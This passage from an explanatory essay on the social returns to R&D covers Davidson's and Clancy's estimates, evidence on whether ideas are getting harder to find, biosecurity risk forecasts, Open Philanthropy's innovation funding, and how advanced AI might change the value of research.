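The dispute affects whether a funder can hope to raise the growth rate permanently. Tyler Cowen argues that even a small chance of doing so deserves a lot of weight. In Davidson's model, permanently devoting a larger share of output to R&D raises the growth rate only temporarily. Davidson is also reluctant to give much weight to unlikely scenarios with enormous benefits when his estimate leaves out the possible harms of research.

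Since 2025, economists have used data on individual firms to test the original finding. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort directly with productivity growth, so their method can't separate a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. If farmers didn't buy a better seed, for example, crop yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. They measured separately how many patents firms get from their research and how closely patents correlate with growth.

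Patents per unit of research have risen on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of this work, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to rule out no change. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. The essay attributes the decline in growth to weaker competition, in which the best firms take less business from less productive rivals than they used to.

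*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports similar results for American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The effect of R&D on a firm's productivity rose sharply, but new ideas also became obsolete faster as rivals overtook them. Part of one firm's higher return may therefore come at another's expense, in which case society gains less than the firm does.

This work weakens the case for Davidson's steep parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't give a value to replace it. In his model an idea is whatever raises TFP by 1%, and a patent doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in TFP. Firms may also patent more readily than they used to. And if the obstacle is instead that markets make poor use of inventions, paying for more inventions won't remove it. Even if ideas had stopped getting harder to find, the hand calculation puts the return to R&D at no more than about 300X.

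### Depletion and better targeting

When Davidson published his summary, one reader objected that TFP misses much of what research achieves, because natural resources become harder to extract over time. Oil companies once drilled easily reached wells in Saudi Arabia and now drill deep under the ocean floor. Without new technology, each barrel would cost far more, so some research is needed just to stop productivity from falling. The reader put this unmeasured progress at 2% a year, on top of the 1% in the model, which tripled the return. The reader then multiplied the return by two for new businesses that technology makes possible and by seven for a future without stagnation, bringing R&D to 1.89 times the funding bar.

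Davidson replied that he hadn't considered depletion and that it would raise the return, but he thought the effect would be small because extracting raw materials is a small part of the economy. If extraction were 5% of output, for example, hidden progress of 2% a year in that sector would add only 0.1 percentage points to overall growth. In the reader's calculation, R&D reaches 63% of the bar without the tripling.

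Another reader pointed out that average R&D includes a lot of work that does little for growth, and thought that a funder who chose carefully might do orders of magnitude better. Davidson agreed that a funder could probably beat the average, but he would be surprised if anyone could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and consistently beat it by more than a factor of five. Five times the average is 225X, and a project needs to be about 22 times as good as average to reach 1,000X. He thought the average was most useful for judging policies that increase research without choosing the projects, such as admitting more skilled immigrants or increasing general government research budgets.

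## How do advocacy, technological risk and advanced AI change the comparison?

If a group campaigns successfully for more visas for skilled workers, companies and universities pay the salaries of the researchers who arrive, and the group's funder pays only for the campaign. Davidson expected some spending of this kind to meet a funding bar that direct research funding does not.

Matt Clancy, the economist who runs the funder's innovation grants, worked through an example in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, the part of R&D that studies how nature works. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion a year on improving scientific institutions, and every dollar of science then goes 10% further. That is like having $36 billion of extra science. Clancy estimates that the average dollar of science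 scores 70X, so the return is:

36 × 70 = 2,520X

Clancy said at the time that he had made up the 10%, and the result is proportional to it. A 1% improvement would score about 250X. The $1 billion would have to make science 4% more effective to reach a bar of 1,000X, and just over 8% more effective to reach 2,100X. Campaigns can also fail, and one with a one-in-ten chance of success would have to achieve ten times as much when it succeeds to reach the same bar.

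The calculation counts only the funder's own money. That is reasonable for a reform that makes existing budgets go further, but a campaign for a bigger research budget also commits taxpayers' money that could have been spent elsewhere. Davidson thinks a typical dollar of government spending in a rich country does many times less good than a dollar given to the very poor, so moving some of that spending into research would probably still be a gain.

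Some research leads others to invest in more research. Early work on solar panels, for example, may have made further work profitable for companies sooner. A project can also displace later funding by using up a promising idea that another funder would have supported. Davidson's estimate doesn't adjust for either effect.

### What the funder did with the estimates

Davidson wrote that Open Philanthropy might take up skilled immigration or science policy partly because of his modelling. Four months later, in November 2022, it launched an Innovation Policy programme to raise growth without unduly increasing the risks from new technologies. By March 2025 it had given more than $20 million to speed up science and technology, some of it before the programme's formal launch. Recipients included the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has worked with the US National Science Foundation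 on new ways to fund ambitious projects.

Open Philanthropy then combined this work with its campaigns for more housing in a single fund, which it described in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). It planned to spend at least $120 million over three years, half of it from Good Ventures. The announcement cites Davidson's and Clancy's calculations as evidence that research has even higher returns than Jones and Summers found.

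In the comments on Open Philanthropy's forum post about the fund, Alexander Berger wrote that the funder used 70X internally for average scientific research, a figure that comes from Clancy. The bar was then about 2,100X, so a grant had to do 30 times as much good as paying for average science. Berger wrote that the innovation grants so far had met that bar, but he gave no calculation for any of them and agreed that it was "totally reasonable to be skeptical". Under the 1,000X bar that the funder adopted in July 2026, the same grants would need to do about 14 times as much good as average science.

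The housing grants depend much less on these estimates, because faster innovation in denser cities was a relatively small part of the value the funder placed on new homes. It valued one extra home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, so a grant met its funding threshold if it led to a new home for every $200 or so.

### The harms that Davidson left out

Leverage multiplies the harms of research as well as its benefits. A reform that makes all of science more productive, or a visa rule that admits researchers in every field, also speeds up discoveries that people could misuse. Davidson's estimate omits these harms. He warned that they might greatly outweigh the benefits for some kinds of research, and that it would be a mistake to act on his estimate without considering them.

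Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a revision of a 2023 report, tries to account for technological risks. He asks what would happen if the world stopped doing science for a year. Technology would eventually have one year of 0.75% growth instead of 1%, and medical progress would be set back by about seven months. These effects would come long after the pause, because Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person.

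In his preferred model, science scores 69X before counting any harms. Higher incomes provide 39X, longer lives 25X, and the combination of the two another 5X. A simpler model gives 331X, mostly because it assumes a lost year of medical progress slows population growth forever.

The 39X from income is close to Davidson's 45X largely by chance. Clancy attributes about 3.5 times as much growth to each dollar of science as Davidson does to each dollar of R&D, but he discounts the future much more heavily, at 2% a year. This discount allows for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. A benefit 74 years away therefore counts for 22% of an immediate one, compared with 86% at Davidson's rate of 0.2%.

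Clancy weighs these benefits against the danger that advances in biology will make it easier for small groups to cause pandemics deliberately. He calls the period when this is possible the "time of perils". A year without science would delay its start by a year, so everyone alive would face one less year of the extra risk.

Clancy estimates the risk using a 2022 forecasting tournament. About 170 people took part. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were specialists in various risks, including 14 in biosecurity. They could earn prizes for accuracy and for predicting what the other group would say. The two groups argued online for months but never reached agreement.

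| Forecast | Extra deaths per year, as a share of the population | Score for science, ignoring extinction | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69X | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68X | 1 in 625,000 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48X | 1 in 4,375 |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 | not included |

Extinction aside, the benefits of science far exceed the harms under either forecast. Extra deaths would have to reach 0.13% of the population every year to cancel the benefits, or about 0.15% in the simpler model. This break-even rate is more than three times what the experts forecast. It is also somewhat higher than the death rate from covid-19 in 2021, which *The Economist* estimates at about 0.1% of the world's people.

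The risk of extinction can reverse this verdict, because extinction would also destroy everything that people might have enjoyed afterwards. Using the experts' forecast, Clancy finds that a pause would be better if the future beyond our present era is worth more than about 95 years of today's global wellbeing. Using the superforecasters' forecast, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

These thresholds come from comparing the benefit of science with the risk. After subtracting the harm from the deaths that the experts expect, a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present wellbeing. A 1-in-4,375 chance of losing 95 years of that wellbeing is also an expected loss of about eight days.

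If population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, Davidson's discount rate of 0.2% makes the future worth about 1,750 years of today's wellbeing. This value lies between the two thresholds, so it favours a pause if the experts are right but is far too low to favour one if the superforecasters are right.

### Whose forecast to believe

Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Pessimism also seemed to carry over between unrelated subjects. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy suspects that people who are too gloomy about catastrophes are more likely to become experts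 in them. He also cites a 2014 exercise in which specialists' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, compared with the one that apparently occurred.

Even if the experts are right about the danger, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the necessary discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science now would only deprive us of its benefits. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction. That leaves a probability of 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%, that faster science isn't worth the danger.

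Clancy accepts that even a 6% chance of a very large loss can outweigh the benefits of faster science. That chance averages out to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 70,000. At that level of risk, a future worth roughly 2,000 years of today's wellbeing would be enough to favour a pause. This rough estimate leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science lowers the risk that experts forecast. Clancy declined to combine his probabilities into a final figure because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, with somewhat more weight on speed.

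The funder's own biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate the biological risks of the coming decades, according to *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders. Berger and Oehlsen find this view unusually plausible, given the team's expertise and evidence that has come out since the tournament. They also write that there is no principled reason to ignore unlikely catastrophes just because they are hard to forecast.

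Because of this disagreement, the funder devotes about 20% of its grants for improving science to work that should also help with biosecurity. It believes this is enough for its science grants to reduce biological risk overall. The essay doesn't show how the funder arrived at 20%.

### Can faster progress shorten the danger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) argues for acceleration even when growth is dangerous. As Clancy explains it, inventors in the model can work on ordinary technology or on safety. As a society gets richer, its people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so it spends more on safety. Faster growth raises the risk in each year, but people also become rich enough to deal with the danger sooner. If this happens early enough, the total risk is lower.

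Some evidence suggests that research does move towards new threats. US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. About 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned covid-19. The biosecurity experts in the tournament also expected danger to fall eventually. Their forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity is 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13% after that.

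But attention doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Effective treatment for AIDS took many years to develop, and the mRNA vaccines for covid-19 rested on decades of earlier research. Clancy calculates that a reform equivalent to one extra year of science would need to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make extinction less likely overall, while an ordinary year of science reduces mortality by only about 0.26%.

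The timing of the acceleration also matters. A single extra year of science before the danger begins would bring both the start and the end of the danger forward by a year, so people would be exposed for as long as before. A lasting 10% increase in the pace of progress would shorten a dangerous period of 30 years to about 27. If something else, such as advanced AI, will end the danger on a fixed date, faster progress in ordinary science would only make the danger start earlier.

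### If AI takes over research

Davidson considers AI mainly as a way for growth to continue. He calls a technology growth-enhancing if it would let productivity keep growing at a steady rate without more human researchers. His main example is AI that does research by itself. How such AI affects the value of today's R&D depends on whether today's R&D changes when the AI arrives.

If today's R&D doesn't change when advanced AI arrives, advanced AI makes that R&D less valuable. Machines would do an enormous amount of research later, so the productivity gap created by today's R&D would shrink faster.

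Today's R&D could be worth much more if it brings forward the date when a fixed number of researchers can sustain 1% growth. In Davidson's rough calculation, technology is about to reach that level, and the world spends an extra 1% of its output on research, which moves technology forward by half a year. The world then reaches the level half a year sooner, and incomes are 0.5% higher in every later year. The benefit adds up to 50 times the cost over 100 years and 250 times over 500. These returns are the same as if ideas stopped getting harder to find, and they again imply a score of about 300X.

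The gain is smaller if the technology is further off. If it is 50 years away and the world's annual research has doubled by then, the same extra spending brings it forward by only three months.

The return to R&D is much larger if AI makes growth speed up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson had studied whether world output could grow by 30% a year. AI could restore the feedback that made research so valuable in 1800, because a richer economy can build more machines to do research, much as better farming once fed more researchers. Bringing this faster growth forward could multiply the return to R&D by well over 100, to more than 4,500X.

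An average dollar of R&D probably does little to hasten AI. Clancy left AI out of his risk model partly because large companies, rather than academic scientists, were driving its progress. Those companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast. A grant for crop science or chemistry probably has almost no effect on when AI arrives, and AI's arrival then lowers the grant's value. Immigration advocacy may do more to hasten AI, since the funder says it supports this work partly to help the United States and other democracies attract AI talent.

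### Why reducing the risks came first

Open Philanthropy's team working on the long-term future already took the prospect of powerful AI seriously, and it thought that reducing the risks would do more good than speeding up growth. Davidson agreed, and he did not conclude that a funder who expects powerful AI should try to hasten it. He did not calculate a score for AI safety in the funder's units, so this ranking rests on a separate judgement about how bad the risks are and how much funding can reduce them.

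Davidson gave the AI scenario no weight in his 45X figure, though he was very uncertain how much the wellbeing team should give it. One reason he left it out was worldview diversification, the funder's practice of dividing its money between teams that work from different assumptions about ethics and the future. He was reluctant to let the wellbeing team's priorities depend on a technology that many people outside the funder thought less likely than the funder did. He also thought R&D would not look good on a mixture of the two teams' views if it was the best option under neither.

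Berger and Oehlsen give fuller reasons for putting safety first in AI while also funding progress elsewhere. They think that AI will most likely turn out very well, but that the worst outcomes are extremely bad and companies have too little incentive to prevent them. A company that makes AI safer pays for the work and may fall behind its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that philanthropists' money would add little there, but it could do a good deal for safety. Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends on society spending more on safety as it gets richer, but Berger and Oehlsen think that companies and governments are spending too little on it.

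Berger and Oehlsen also argue that safety helps progress. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 set off a public backlash that held back nuclear power in the United States, although nuclear power is among the safest sources of energy. Self-driving cars became more useful as they became safer. Berger and Oehlsen accept that safety rules can also do harm, as when ethics reviews delay low-risk studies for months. Their argument supports funding both safety and progress, but it doesn't show how to divide the money between them.

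By July 2026 the prospect of AI was also affecting the wellbeing budget. Coefficient Giving wrote that AI "may be transformative in the coming years" and gave this as a secondary reason to spend more on global health now. If the world handles the transition to advanced AI safely, it could become so much richer that poor countries need far less aid, so a dollar may do more good now than later. This reasoning favours grants that help people soon, such as vaccines and cash transfers, over research that takes decades to help anyone.

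The funder had also begun to look for wellbeing projects that take AI into account. In June 2026 Mousa, one of its programme officers, invited proposals for research and practical work on health and incomes in a world transformed by AI. Mousa noted that global health philanthropy had usually assumed the future would be much like the past.
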